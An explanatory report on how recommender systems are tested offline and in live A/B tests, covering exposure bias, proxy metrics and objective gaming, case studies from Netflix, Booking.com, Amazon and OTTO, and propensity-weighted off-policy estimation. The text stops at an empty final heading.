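# Offline Tests, Live Outcomes and Undetected Objective Gaming in Recommender Systems

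## How recommenders are tested before launch, and what counts as undetected gaming

A recommender system is software that picks a few items, such as videos, songs, posts or products, to show a particular person from a collection too large for anyone to browse. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, trace modern recommenders to the early 1990s. In 1992 Xerox PARC built Tapestry, an email filter that used other readers' opinions of a message. Two years later the GroupLens system automated the idea for news by finding people whose ratings resembled a reader's and recommending what they had rated highly. The task is to find a function f(u, i) for the usefulness of item i to user u, and to show each user the items with the highest values. Designers can't observe usefulness directly, so they estimate it from what people do.

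Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, written for students, describes how large platforms choose recommendations in three stages. Candidate generation quickly narrows the collection; at YouTube it reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A slower, more precise model then scores those candidates and keeps about ten. Re-ranking applies the remaining rules, such as removing items the user has disliked or ranking fresh ones higher.

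The code that X (2026) published for its For You feed shows what can go into a score. For each candidate post, a neural network predicts the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering, and blocking the author. The post's score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. The weights determine what the feed favours. In a hypothetical feed where a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10, a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.25. It ranks below a post with chances of 10% and 2%, which scores 0.30. If the reply weight is lowered to 1, the first post ranks higher.

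The platform keeps a log of what it showed, to whom, and how each person responded, and engineers retrain the model on this log. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes this process as a loop from user to data to model and back to the user. The log is therefore partly a product of the recommender itself, which causes most of the problems with testing.

### From log to launch

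A team can directly test whether a new model beats the one in service by running an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to the old or the new system and compares the two. The comparison uses online metrics, which are quantities measured on live users, such as click rate, watch time or retention. *UniFormer* (2026) reports that the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou tested a new ranking model on 5% of the traffic on its largest video channel for seven days. Watch time rose by 0.73% on the main app and 1.11% on the Lite version.

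It takes a lot of traffic to distinguish effects that small from noise. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) puts the wait at weeks or months for the noisier measures. During that time, some users get the worse system. Teams therefore start with an offline metric, a score computed on a log without showing anything to new users. They train the model on one part of the log and check how well its recommendations match the user responses in the other part, which is hidden from the model.

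*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard procedure. Researchers collect a dataset, score the algorithm on held-out data and compare it with other algorithms, then deploy it and look at online metrics. Most academics have no platform to deploy on, so they stop at the comparison. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes offline evaluation as the dominant paradigm in research.

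Companies use offline scores to decide which changes to a recommender get a live test. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes the process at DASHEN, a gaming-community app owned by NetEase. Engineers merge click and watch-time scores into one offline number, choose promising candidates for an A/B test on limited traffic, and bring the results to a Launch Review, which decides on full rollout. Language-model agents now do much of the early work. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that YouTube runs on the order of a hundred experiments a week with agents, compared with one to ten by hand. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a 31-day campaign at Meta in which agents trained 1,097 variants of a ranker for search suggestions and kept 325 of the changes on offline evidence alone, after which one combined model went to a live test.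 Variants that lose offline are never shown to users, so any flaw in the offline score affects which variants are compared in the live test.

### Three offline scores

Root mean squared error, or RMSE, suits systems that predict star ratings, and the Netflix Prize of 2006 made it famous. For n held-out ratings:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × Σ (predicted − actual)² ]

Suppose a model predicts 4, 3 and 5 stars for three films that the user rated 5, 3 and 3. The errors are 1, 0 and 2, and their squares average 5/3. The RMSE is the square root of that average, about 1.29 stars, and a lower value is better.

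Researchers have largely moved from predicting ratings to ranking items, since a user meets a list and never sees the predicted number. The simplest ranking score is the hit rate:

hit rate at k = (held-out clicks whose item is in the model's top k) ÷ (all held-out clicks)

If testers hide four clicks from the model and its top ten recommendations include the clicked item in three of those cases, the hit rate at 10 is 0.75.

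Hit rate ignores position within the list. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, gives more credit to items near the top:

DCG at k = Σ rel(j) ÷ log₂(j + 1), summed over positions j = 1 to k

nDCG at k = DCG at k ÷ the DCG of the best possible order

Here rel(j) is 1 if the user clicked the item in position j and 0 otherwise. Graded versions use ratings instead. Suppose the user clicked two items and the model ranks them first and third. The DCG is 1/log₂2 + 1/log₂4 = 1.5. The best order would put them first and second, for a DCG of about 1.63, so nDCG is 1.5/1.63, or about 0.92.

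All of these scores need a recorded response to compare against. RMSE skips films the user never rated. Hit rate and nDCG, in their usual form, give no credit for an item the user didn't click, whether the user disliked it or was never shown it.

### Items P and Q

For example, suppose an old system has two items to offer, P and Q. It shows P to 90 randomly chosen users and Q to another 10. The click rate is 20% for P and 50% for Q. The team then uses the clicks in this log to score two candidate systems, one that always recommends P and one that always recommends Q.

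| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Users who saw the item | 90 | 10 |
| Share who clicked | 20% | 50% |
| Clicks in the log | 18 | 5 |
| Offline hit rate of always recommending it | 18/23 = 78% | 5/23 = 22% |
| Clicks per 100 live users | 20 | 50 |

"Always P" wins offline by more than three to one but would lose live by more than two to one. The cause is exposure bias, which arises because people can respond only to what the old system showed them. The probability that the old system showed a given item to a given user is the item's propensity, here 0.9 for P and 0.1 for Q. The offline score compares 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 with 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, while the live result depends only on the 0.2 and the 0.5. A bigger log does not help, because a million users split in the same way would still give 78% and 22%. A team that knows the propensities can correct the bias by dividing each item's offline score by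 its propensity.

In real logs, exposure depends on more than the system's choices. Chen and colleagues also list popularity and the user's own background among the factors that determine it. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes how competition also affects the logs, with an item getting fewer clicks because the system tends to show it beside popular alternatives.

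*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) examines how far ordinary logs mislead by ranking the same recommendation models twice, once using a conventional log and once using much denser feedback. The denser feedback was gathered by asking people about, or showing them, far more items than they would normally see. The paper measures agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

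On the film-rating dataset MovieLens, the best of their log-based designs reached a τ of only 0.43, and the model that did best on the dense top-ten test ranked no higher than 23rd under any of them. On KuaiRec, a Kuaishou dataset in which 1,411 users responded to nearly all of 3,327 videos, every design gave a negative τ, from −0.17 to −0.59. Exposure bias is probably not the only cause of the KuaiRec result, because the researchers also fed watch ratios to some models as if they were ratings and could not split the data by time, and they did not separate these effects. The MovieLens comparison rests on just 51 people, and neither dense dataset is a live test. Even so, a log-based test that largely reverses the order of models is a poor way to screen them.

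### A lost gain, a gamed proxy, a changed world

If the team had launched "always P", it would have collected 20 clicks per 100 users, compared with 23 for the old mixture, despite the offline gain. With enough traffic, an A/B test on clicks would have shown the drop, and the team would have stopped the launch. Li and colleagues had a similar case at Meta. Their first agents optimised a score for predicting clicks, and much of that score came from searches where the user was clearly heading for a known destination. Predicting these obvious clicks better did not reliably improve live results. The Meta team then changed the objective to put 70% of the weight on what people did after the click, and the resulting model raised search volume by 0.23% in an A/B test.

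Chance can also produce a gain that later vanishes. Zhang and colleagues describe a "KEEP ratchet," in which their system could accept a change after a single offline run and make it the baseline for later experiments. A change accepted because of a lucky run then stayed in the baseline permanently, and a string of such changes would look like steady progress. Their records establish this mechanism but not how many accepted changes were flukes.

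Suppose instead that Q is a headline that promises something the article lacks, so half the users click and most of them leave annoyed. "Always Q" wins the live test by 50 clicks to 23, but it is the wrong choice. Clicks here are a proxy, a measurable quantity that the team optimises in place of the outcome it wants, and the proxy really has risen. Objective gaming means raising a proxy in a way that does not serve the outcome it stood for, or harms it. The term does not imply intent. Correcting exposure bias does not prevent gaming, and here it makes things worse, because a perfect estimate of clicks would have favoured Q, which the crude hit rate would have rejected by accident. A separate measurement of quality might have caught the problem. *SAGE* (2026) describes a job-search service that tracks the relevance of its results alongside engagement (recorded actions such as clicks, viewing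 time, comments and shares) to catch declines that engagement does not immediately show.

Launching a recommender can also change it, because its recommendations change users' behaviour and that behaviour becomes its next training data. This cycle is called a feedback loop. If "always P" goes live, for example, the next log contains no responses to Q, so retraining on that log can't reveal that half the users would have clicked Q. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) proves, for a simplified setting, that a recommender that ignores exposure bias and retrains on its own results devotes an ever larger share of its recommendations to items that already had high propensity.

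Users may change along with the data. In one simulation by Krauth and colleagues, every recommendation on a topic makes the user like that topic a little more and all others a little less. Such an effect on real people is called an induced preference shift. Suppliers may change too, as publishers notice what the feed promotes and make more of it. An A/B test can miss this entirely because both groups of users draw on the same supply, a form of what statisticians call interference.

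Vanished gains, gaming and feedback loops require different evidence. A before-and-after comparison of one metric is enough to show that a gain has vanished. Showing gaming requires measuring both the proxy and the outcome and finding that they diverge. Showing a feedback loop requires following users, suppliers or data over time, and preferably knowing what they would have been like under another system.

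### What "undetected" can mean

Some tests cannot detect certain effects, however carefully a team runs them. For example, a team cannot learn from a raw hit rate that Q is the more attractive item, and a seven-day experiment will miss an effect that takes three months to build up.

Other effects would have been visible if anyone had measured them. Hidasi and Czapp observe that even A/B testing only approximates a recommender's true goal, because it depends on the indicators a company can measure. *UniFormer* reports results for Kuaishou on time in the app, watch time, video views, likes, comments and saved videos. If a viewer stayed ten minutes longer and later regretted it, the visit would still count as an improvement on most of these measures.

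Some effects were noticed but accepted. The Meta model that raised search volume also made the page slower to appear. Li and colleagues say that the launch traded page speed for search volume, and that an agent optimising a pure quality objective would not raise this trade-off on its own. A slower page is a mild harm, and the trade may have been sensible. But companies can accept more serious effects in the same way, and an outsider who sees only the launched product cannot tell whether the company missed an effect or knew about it and launched anyway. Finding out usually takes internal documents or a candid paper.

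### Goodhart's law and the argument over "unintended"

The general hazard is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Watch time, for example, may track satisfaction well while nobody is optimising it, but a system trained to raise watch time will favour any videos that hold people without satisfying them. Objective gaming in a recommender is an instance of what AI researchers call specification gaming, in which a system meets its objective as written but misses the purpose.

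Wang and colleagues write the problem down as two nested optimisations:

θ*(Φ) = the θ that minimises L_proxy(D; θ, Φ)

Φ* = the Φ that maximises M(θ*(Φ))

In the inner problem, training adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise a proxy loss on the log D. Φ stands for everything the engineers choose, including the definition of the reward. In the outer problem, they look for the Φ whose trained model does best on M, the live "north star" metrics, within limits on cost. A lower proxy loss does not guarantee a higher M. The paper warns that a model can improve its loss on a badly defined reward while user satisfaction suffers. A reward that counts only clicks will show a lower loss than one that combines clicks with satisfaction, because clicks are easier to predict, so a team that compared raw losses would choose the reward that ignores satisfaction. M is itself a set of business metrics and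 only indirectly measures satisfaction, which Wang and colleagues call the actual goal.

People disagree about whether these results are "unintended." X's published formula ranks posts by the sum of their predicted engagement. If such a feed fills with posts that provoke angry replies, a critic can fairly say that it did what its owner built it to do. Castells and Jannach note that a recommender's utility function may include the provider's profit as well as the value to the user, and a company that earns money from attention has reason to want it regardless of its value to users.

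Some evidence, however, suggests that companies don't pursue engagement alone. X gives negative weights to blocks and reports, with the stated aim of pushing down posts the user would probably dislike. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* found that predicted negative feedback already carried a high weight in the company's earlier formula. Companies that wanted only engagement would have little use for these weights, except perhaps to keep people from leaving.

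The fairest way to judge objective gaming is against the purpose the company gave for the proxy. If the company said it used watch time to measure satisfaction, and watch time rose while satisfaction fell, that is objective gaming, even if the extra viewing helped sell advertising. If the company wanted only engagement, the proxy was the goal and the system worked as intended, though the harm may be just as great.

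## 2006 to 2025: how often offline gains survived contact with live users

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It released about 100 million ratings that 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films, and withheld another 2.8 million for scoring. On the half of the withheld ratings that decided the prize, Cinematch had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 0.9525, so the target was 0.8572. Nearly three years later two coalitions of teams reached 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. Netflix awarded the prize to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which had submitted its entry 20 minutes before the other coalition.

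The contest was based on the assumption that a system which predicts ratings better will also recommend better. In April 2012, Netflix engineers Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico described on the company's technology blog how it had used the results. Netflix took two methods from the entry that won a smaller progress prize in 2007. Matrix factorisation gives each user and film a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The other method was an early kind of neural network. Netflix rebuilt both to handle more than 5 billion ratings and to update as customers added new ones, then put them into service. It tested some of the methods behind the final winning ensemble only offline, and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

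By then Netflix's business had also shifted from DVDs toward streaming. Customers who ordered DVDs were choosing films to watch later in the week, and their ratings were Netflix's main feedback. Streaming customers want a film to watch now, and Netflix can see what they play and whether they finish it.

Netflix reported no live test of the winning Netflix Prize ensemble, so nobody knows what it would have done for viewers, although people often cite Netflix's decision not to use it as proof that offline accuracy is worthless. The two methods Netflix deployed had a combined RMSE of about 0.88, which gave roughly three-quarters of the ensemble's improvement. The engineers decided that the remaining quarter did not justify the work of deploying the full ensemble, and predicting ratings mattered less to them each year.

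### The most popular stories at swissinfo.ch

Researchers with access to a working website could run the comparison that the prize had left out. *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (Garcin, Faltings and colleagues, 2014) tested several recommenders on a Swiss news site, both on logs and on live readers. Recommending the most popular stories to everyone was the best strategy on the logs but the worst on the live site. Context trees, which predict a visitor's next story from the sequence of stories just read, did better with live readers. They raised the click rate by up to 35% and the length of visits by a factor of 2.5.

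The 35% figure compares context trees with random recommendations, and only in longer visits, according to a reader's notes on the paper (2022). The same notes report that moving the recommendations from the bottom of the page to the top more than doubled the click rate. If so, layout mattered more than the choice of algorithm, and a log-based accuracy score does not account for layout.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers explains the reversal. Maksai, Garcin and Faltings (2015), in *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*, describe three weeks of data from the site. One part contained 227,000 clicks by 188,000 users who saw no recommendations. The other contained 168,000 clicks by people who saw three recommended stories at a time, which came from a random picker, a most-popular list or a context tree. Offline accuracy was the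 share of clicks in the first part that an algorithm could predict. A list of popular stories does well on that test because many people read popular stories, but it is of little use to live readers because they have usually seen those stories already.

Suppose 40 of every 100 readers open the lead story whether or not the site recommends it, while 2 open a report on Alpine farming unaided and 10 open it when the site recommends it. The lead story scores higher offline, 40 to 2, but recommending it adds no readers, while recommending the farming report adds 8. Dividing by the propensities corrected the exposure bias in the example of items P and Q, but it would not correct this error. Even a perfect estimate of how many people click the lead story when they see it would not show how many would have read it anyway.

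Maksai and colleagues then looked for offline measures that could forecast the live click rate. They considered 17 measures of accuracy and other qualities, such as diversity (how much the recommended items differ), coverage (how much of the collection gets recommended) and serendipity (how far useful recommendations are also unexpected). On the swissinfo.ch data, forecasts based on accuracy alone had an average error of 5.04 clicks per 10,000 recommendations. Assuming that the click rate never changed gave a smaller error of 4.58. Forecasts that used one measure each of accuracy, diversity, coverage and serendipity reduced the error to 2.03.

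These forecasts tracked changes in one algorithm's click rate over ten-minute intervals, which is easier than predicting which of two algorithms will perform better. The weights on the four measures also differed between algorithms and between the three news datasets, and the researchers found no formula that worked for all of them.

### Smaller live comparisons

Outside news, Beel, Genzmehr and colleagues (2013) had already found in *A Comparative Analysis of Offline and Online Evaluations* that offline and online tests of a research-paper recommender often contradicted each other.

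One possible objection to such comparisons is that the log and the live test covered different people. Rossetti, Stella and Zanker (2016), in *Contrasting Offline and Online Results when Evaluating Recommendation Algorithms*, avoided this by using the same participants for both. They used the MovieLens film-rating dataset and collected 100 invited users' reactions to the algorithms' recommendations. They concluded that the offline ranking of the algorithms clearly contradicted the online one. Peska and Vojtas (2020), in *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, described the same results more mildly, as similar rankings with some exceptions. When a study compares only a few algorithms, one swapped pair can support either description. The 2016 study also measured volunteers' feedback on film suggestions rather than customers' decisions about how to spend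 an evening.

Peska and Vojtas compared offline and live results at a Czech travel agency. They scored 800 variants of a recommender offline on 18 metrics, then tested 12 of them on the live site for a month. Two of the 12 had almost the same offline ranking scores, each with an nDCG of 0.21 on the top 100 items. Among visitors who had looked at five tours or fewer, however, their click rates were 1.12% and 0.56%, the best and worst results of the test. In the offline test, tours the visitor had already opened made up 20% of the better variant's top ten suggestions, but only about 4% of the worse one's. The researchers suspect that this explains the difference in clicks, since people shopping for a holiday may want to go back to something they liked.

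Recommenders that scored higher on the usual offline ranking metrics tended to get more live clicks from newcomers, but fewer from people who had already looked at 16 or more tours. Perhaps those people had run out of obvious choices and wanted something different. The evidence is thin because the 12 recommenders drew 928 clicks in total, or about 77 each, and splitting those by type of visitor leaves even fewer in each group.

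In *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023) deployed five models on each of five services, including a pet shop, a fashion shop and a video-streaming site, and measured clicks for 18 days. Their offline score was recall, which is much the same as the hit rate. Standard recall correctly identified the live winner 12.86% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice among five models.

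It helped to hide only each user's latest action and predict it from earlier ones, so that the model could not learn from anything the user did later. It also helped to give less credit for predicting popular items, by weighting each correct prediction by p^(−β), where p is the item's popularity and β sets the size of the penalty. At the best setting, β = 0.3, an item 100 times as popular as another counted for about a quarter as much. The adjusted score picked the live winner 34.29% of the time.

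Those percentages are less precise than they look. They represent 9 and 24 successes out of 70, but the 70 cases come from only five services, each tested at 14 list lengths, and results for a top-nine and a top-ten list on the same service are hardly independent. The researchers also chose β after seeing which value worked best. The adjustments make sense given the swissinfo.ch case, but even the better score failed to identify the live winner about two times in three.

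### Booking.com's plot

The best-known corporate evidence comes from the travel site Booking.com. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi et al., 2019) reported 23 live comparisons, each between a proven model and a proposed replacement. It plotted the change in a business metric, measured in a randomised trial, against the change in an offline score. For models that sort cases into two classes, the score was the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For models that rank items, it was the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right item comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on.

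The correlation was −0.1, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.27. With only 23 points, the data rule out a strong positive relation but not a weak one. Projects that used machine learning still tended to bring higher returns than successful projects without it. Bernardi and colleagues call offline performance "just a health check", a way to see that a model does roughly what its makers intended.

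They offer four explanations for the missing relation between offline and live gains. One, which they call saturation, is that the business may have nothing left to gain from better predictions. Krauth and colleagues saw something similar in simulation, where online results rose with offline scores but with diminishing returns.

Another possibility is that the old and new models mostly agree, so few customers see any difference. Motohashi (2019), in a Japanese commentary on *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of an old model that is right 80% of the time. The new model fixes half of the old one's errors but makes new errors in 5% of cases, so it is right 85% of the time. The two models disagree in only 15% of cases. Even if bookings rose by 2% among the customers in those cases, total bookings would rise by just 0.3%, which a trial could easily miss.

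The third explanation is that the new model over-optimises a proxy, for example by getting extra clicks that do not lead to bookings. YouTube had by then replaced clicks with watch time for a similar reason. Finally, a model may be so accurate that it puts people off. The paper calls this an uncanny valley and illustrates it with a recommender of travel destinations.

Only the over-optimised proxy is a case of objective gaming. The other three causes would also produce a flat plot, and so would slower pages, which the paper treats separately. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its pages by about 30%, it lost about 0.5% of conversions (visits that end in a booking). A more accurate model could therefore lose its whole gain if it takes longer to compute.

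### Netflix and the wrong problem

Netflix engineers later did report offline gains that disappeared in live tests. *Deep learning for recommender systems* (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company's deep neural networks outperformed well-tuned simpler methods only when engineers added information beyond records of plays. For instance, giving one model the exact time of each past play, instead of coarse categories, raised its offline improvement by more than 30 percentage points. In A/B tests, however, large offline gains sometimes disappeared, and in rare cases the new model did worse than the old one.

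Their explanation starts from the fact that Netflix wants long-term satisfaction but cannot measure it directly, so it trains its models on short-term actions such as plays. Plays may be linked to satisfaction for the recommendations that a simple model makes, but not for others. A simple model cannot fit the record of plays closely enough to make those other recommendations, but a powerful one can. If engineers train a powerful model on the wrong objective, it will optimize that objective more accurately than a simple model would.

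Suppose a viewer would play film A 30% of the time when the service recommends it, and film B, which has a misleading trailer, 40% of the time. Once she starts watching, she enjoys A 80% of the time and B 40% of the time. A weak model does not distinguish between the films and recommends each half the time, so she has a 35% chance of playing the recommended film and a 20% chance of both playing and enjoying it. A stronger model learns that she is more likely to play B and always recommends it. Her chance of playing the film rises to 40%, but her chance of both playing and enjoying it falls to 16%.

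If she would enjoy B 70% of the time, the strong model becomes the better one for her, with a 28% chance of an enjoyable film against the weak model's 26%. A more powerful model does harm only when the behaviour that the simple model failed to learn runs against what viewers value, and nothing about deep learning guarantees that it will.

The wrong-problem argument also may not explain the failed A/B tests, because Steck and colleagues do not say which online metrics stayed flat or fell. In the example, plays went up, as they should in a live test of a model that games plays. Such a model should lose only on some measure of satisfaction. Netflix judges its recommender by retention, the share of members who keep their subscriptions. The argument explains the failures well if the new models raised plays without raising retention. But if plays did not rise either, the offline score mispredicted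 plays, and that error explains the failures without any appeal to satisfaction.

The paper offers explanations for that case too. The networks may have learned which videos people play without learning which plays a recommendation causes. The most-popular list at swissinfo.ch had the same problem. The networks also learned from data that the old system had shaped, and the standard method of reweighting such data works less well for powerful networks.

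Steck and colleagues report that deep learning brought large gains offline and online after many rounds of changes to both models and metrics. One change was to train on videos that members had found by searching as well as on those the homepage had recommended, since members may search for videos they want but were not recommended. The eventual success suggests that the objective and the data were more at fault than the power of the networks. But because the engineers changed models and metrics together, it is unclear how much each contributed. Steck and colleagues do not report a clean test, which would train a weak and a strong model on the same data with the same objective, show both to users, and measure plays and satisfaction for each.

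### Where offline scores did predict live results

The best results for offline testing come from large shops. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models for Amazon's product search. It used interleaving, a live test that merges the results of two models into one list and credits each model with what shoppers buy from its results. Since every shopper compares the two directly, interleaving needs far less traffic than an A/B test. The live data covered billions of queries, and the winner of each pair was the model whose results led to more units sold. The offline tests ran about two million recent queries through the models and computed 36 metrics.

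The live difference was statistically significant in 101 of the 114 pairs. The best metrics, including nDCG on the top ten results with purchases as the mark of relevance, predicted the live winner in 98 of those 101, or 97%. That nDCG was right for 107 of all 114 pairs, so it was right for only 9 of the 13 where the live difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers defined relevance. They also tried an estimate of purchase probability, dividing a product's purchases by the number of times shoppers had seen it and correcting for its position in the list. With this label, agreement on the 101 pairs fell to between 66% and 78%. The metrics that used it were slightly more likely to find a statistically significant difference between two models, but they put the models in the right order less often. The paper does not establish why the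 label that corrects for exposure did worse. It may be noisier for products that few people had seen, and it is further from the live measure, which counted units sold.

In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) deliberately varied a model's offline scores to see how sales changed at the German online shop OTTO. They trained a single model with an adjustable setting that shifts its emphasis between items people will click and items people will order. For two weeks in 2024, they showed five random groups of users recommendations from the model, each group at a different setting, for a total of about 26.5 million impressions.

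For clicks, their offline score was recall on the top 20 items. For orders, they devised "order density", the share of correctly predicted clicks that led to an order:

order density at 20 = (held-out clicks in the top 20 that led to an order) ÷ (all held-out clicks in the top 20)

A 1% rise in recall was associated with a rise of about 0.9% in the live click rate and a fall of about 0.2% in the share of clicks that led to a purchase. Higher order density was associated with a higher purchase share, though the estimate was imprecise (coefficient 1.26, 95% interval 0.33 to 2.19). The product of recall and order density predicted units sold. Favouring clicks sold more goods because the extra clicks outweighed the lower chance of a purchase per click.

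This is good evidence that an offline score can predict sales when a team adjusts one model. It is weaker evidence that the score can help a team choose between models of different designs. The regression used 26.5 million impressions but only five values of each offline score, all from the same network.

Offline results have also held up outside shopping. Peska and Vojtas point to a 2017 competition on job recommendations, in which most of the teams invited to a live round did about as well there as they had offline.

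### What differs between the settings

| Study | What the offline score counted | Live result | What the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcin and colleagues | Stories people read | Clicks on recommendations | Several kinds of news recommender | Offline winner came last live |
| Bernardi and colleagues | Correct predictions and rankings | A business metric | 23 replacements for proven models | Correlation of −0.1 |
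| Kasalický and colleagues | Items users had interacted with | Visits to a recommended item within ten minutes | Five variants of one method on each of five services | Picked the winner 13% of the time, 34% after adjustment |
| Wang, Gao and colleagues | Purchases | Units sold | 114 pairs of search rankers | Up to 97% of clear differences |
| Wilm and Normann | Clicks and orders | Clicks, purchase share and units sold | Five settings of one model | Each score tracked its live counterpart |

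Amazon and OTTO scored their models offline on the same actions they counted in live tests. Booking.com instead tested whether better predictions of one thing would improve a business result that also depends on price, availability and page speed. The purpose of the list matters too. Someone who types "kettle" has already said what they want, so the ranking only has to put the right kettle near the top. A news site's reader hasn't searched for anything and may find the main stories without recommendations.

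The size of the differences also matters, as Amazon's metrics did well on clear differences but only slightly better than chance on the rest. Booking.com was testing improvements to models that already worked, and Kasalický and colleagues were comparing versions of one algorithm, so both were mostly looking for small differences. Amazon had billions of queries for detecting such differences, while the travel agency had 928 clicks. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. The match between the offline label and the live outcome seems the most important, because Amazon's agreement fell by about 20 points when only the label changed.

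### Why a low correlation does not show gaming

It is tempting to read Booking.com's plot as a picture of models gaming their scores. Selection alone could produce much of it. Teams send only promising candidates to a live test, and those candidates have similar offline scores. If r is the correlation across all models, and u is the spread of offline scores among the tested models as a fraction of the spread among all of them, the standard formula for the correlation that remains is:

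r among tested models = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If the correlation between offline scores and live results is 0.8 across all models, and the tested models' offline scores vary one-fifth as much, the correlation among the tested models is about 0.26, just inside Booking.com's interval. Random error in the live results would lower it further. A team could therefore have an excellent offline score for weeding out bad models and still see almost no relation between that score and live results among the models it tests.

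Distinguishing a gamed metric from an offline gain that disappeared in live use requires three measurements: the offline score, the same behaviour among live users, and the outcome that behaviour is meant to represent. Booking.com's plot shows the offline score and the business outcome but not the live behaviour. OTTO had all three. An analyst who looked only at its clicks and the share of clicks leading to a purchase would have seen one rise as the other fell, and might have called it gaming, even though the shop sold more goods.

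High agreement between offline and live results does not rule out gaming either. Amazon's metrics could predict units sold 97% of the time even if many buyers were disappointed with their purchases. If shoppers returned the goods a month later, the offline score and the live test would have agreed on the wrong model.

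## 2010 to 2026: estimating a new recommender's results from old logs

Most of the offline scores in those comparisons measure how well a model predicts what people did under the old system, but before a launch a team would rather know how people will respond to the new one. Counterfactual evaluation, also called off-policy evaluation, uses the old system's log to estimate that response. It corrects for exposure bias by giving more weight to responses to items that the old system rarely showed, and it works only if the old system made some of its choices at random.

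### Replay on Yahoo's front page

The simplest version is replay, which *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) sketched. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) developed the theory and tested it on the main news panel of Yahoo's front page. The panel highlighted one story from a pool of about 20 that editors refreshed every hour. For one group of visitors, Yahoo chose the story at random.

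To evaluate a new algorithm, the researchers went through this random log one visit at a time and checked which story the algorithm would have shown. If it matched the story the visitor had seen, they kept the visit, recorded whether the visitor clicked, and let the algorithm learn from the result. Otherwise they discarded the visit. With K stories shown at random, the probability of a match is 1/K, whoever the visitor is and whatever the algorithm chose. The remaining visits are therefore a fair sample of those the algorithm would have handled on the live site, and their click rate is an unbiased estimate of its live click rate, meaning it would be right on average over many such logs. However, with a pool of 20 stories, only about 5% of the log is usable.

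Over ten days in November 2009, the researchers compared replay with a live system that always showed the story with the highest estimated click rate. The random log contained about 40 million events. Replay's estimates closely matched the live click rates for individual stories and for each day as a whole.

The match depended on how the researchers counted views. People using the live system saw the winning story again each time they came back, while people in the random group usually saw something new. The researchers suspected that people become less likely to click a story the more often they see it, which would violate replay's assumptions, so they counted consecutive views of one story by the same person as a single view.

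Replay was less exact for algorithms that kept learning as they served visitors. Yahoo's business rules sometimes forced a story onto the page, and the log did not record when. The researchers therefore checked whether the ratio of offline to live click rates was the same for different algorithms on the same day. When they plotted one algorithm's daily ratios against another's, the slope was 1.02 for two simple algorithms and 1.11 for a pair that included a more personalised model. A slope of 1 would mean that the two algorithms had the same ratio. An 11% discrepancy matters little when one algorithm is far better, but it could hide a small improvement.

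### Dividing by the propensity

Showing random items to many people is impractical for most companies. In the example of items P and Q, the old system showed P to 90 users, of whom 18 clicked, and Q to 10, of whom 5 clicked. Suppose a new system would show each item to half its users at random. Its true click rate would be halfway between 20% and 50%, or 35%. Replay would keep about 45 views of P and 5 of Q and give a click rate of 23%, the same as the old system's, because the remaining views would still include nine of P for every one of Q.

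Inverse propensity scoring fixes the proportions with weights. For n users in the log:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w × r, where w = new(a|x) ÷ old(a|x)

Here x is what the system knows about the user, a is the item it showed, and r is the recorded reward, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. old(a|x) is the item's propensity, and new(a|x) is the probability that the new system would show it.

To see why the estimate is unbiased, take one user and let q(x, a) be the chance that this user clicks item a after seeing it. The old system shows item a with probability old(a|x), so the expected value of w × r for this user is:

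Σ old(a|x) × [new(a|x) ÷ old(a|x)] × q(x, a) = Σ new(a|x) × q(x, a), summed over all items a

The old propensities cancel, so the right-hand side is the chance that the user would click under the new system. Averaging it over users gives the new system's click rate.

For "always Q", each click on Q has a weight of 1/0.1, or 10, and clicks on P have a weight of zero, so the five clicks on Q count as 50 clicks per 100 users. For "always P", the 18 clicks count as 18/0.9, or 20. These are the true rates of 50% and 20%, and ranking by raw hit rate had reversed their order. For the half-and-half system, the formula gives 10 clicks from P and 25 from Q, or 35%.

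The derivation relies on two conditions. The old system must have had some chance of showing every item the new one would show, because otherwise the formula divides by zero. Also, q(x, a) must be the same after the launch as in the log.

### What the other estimators trade away

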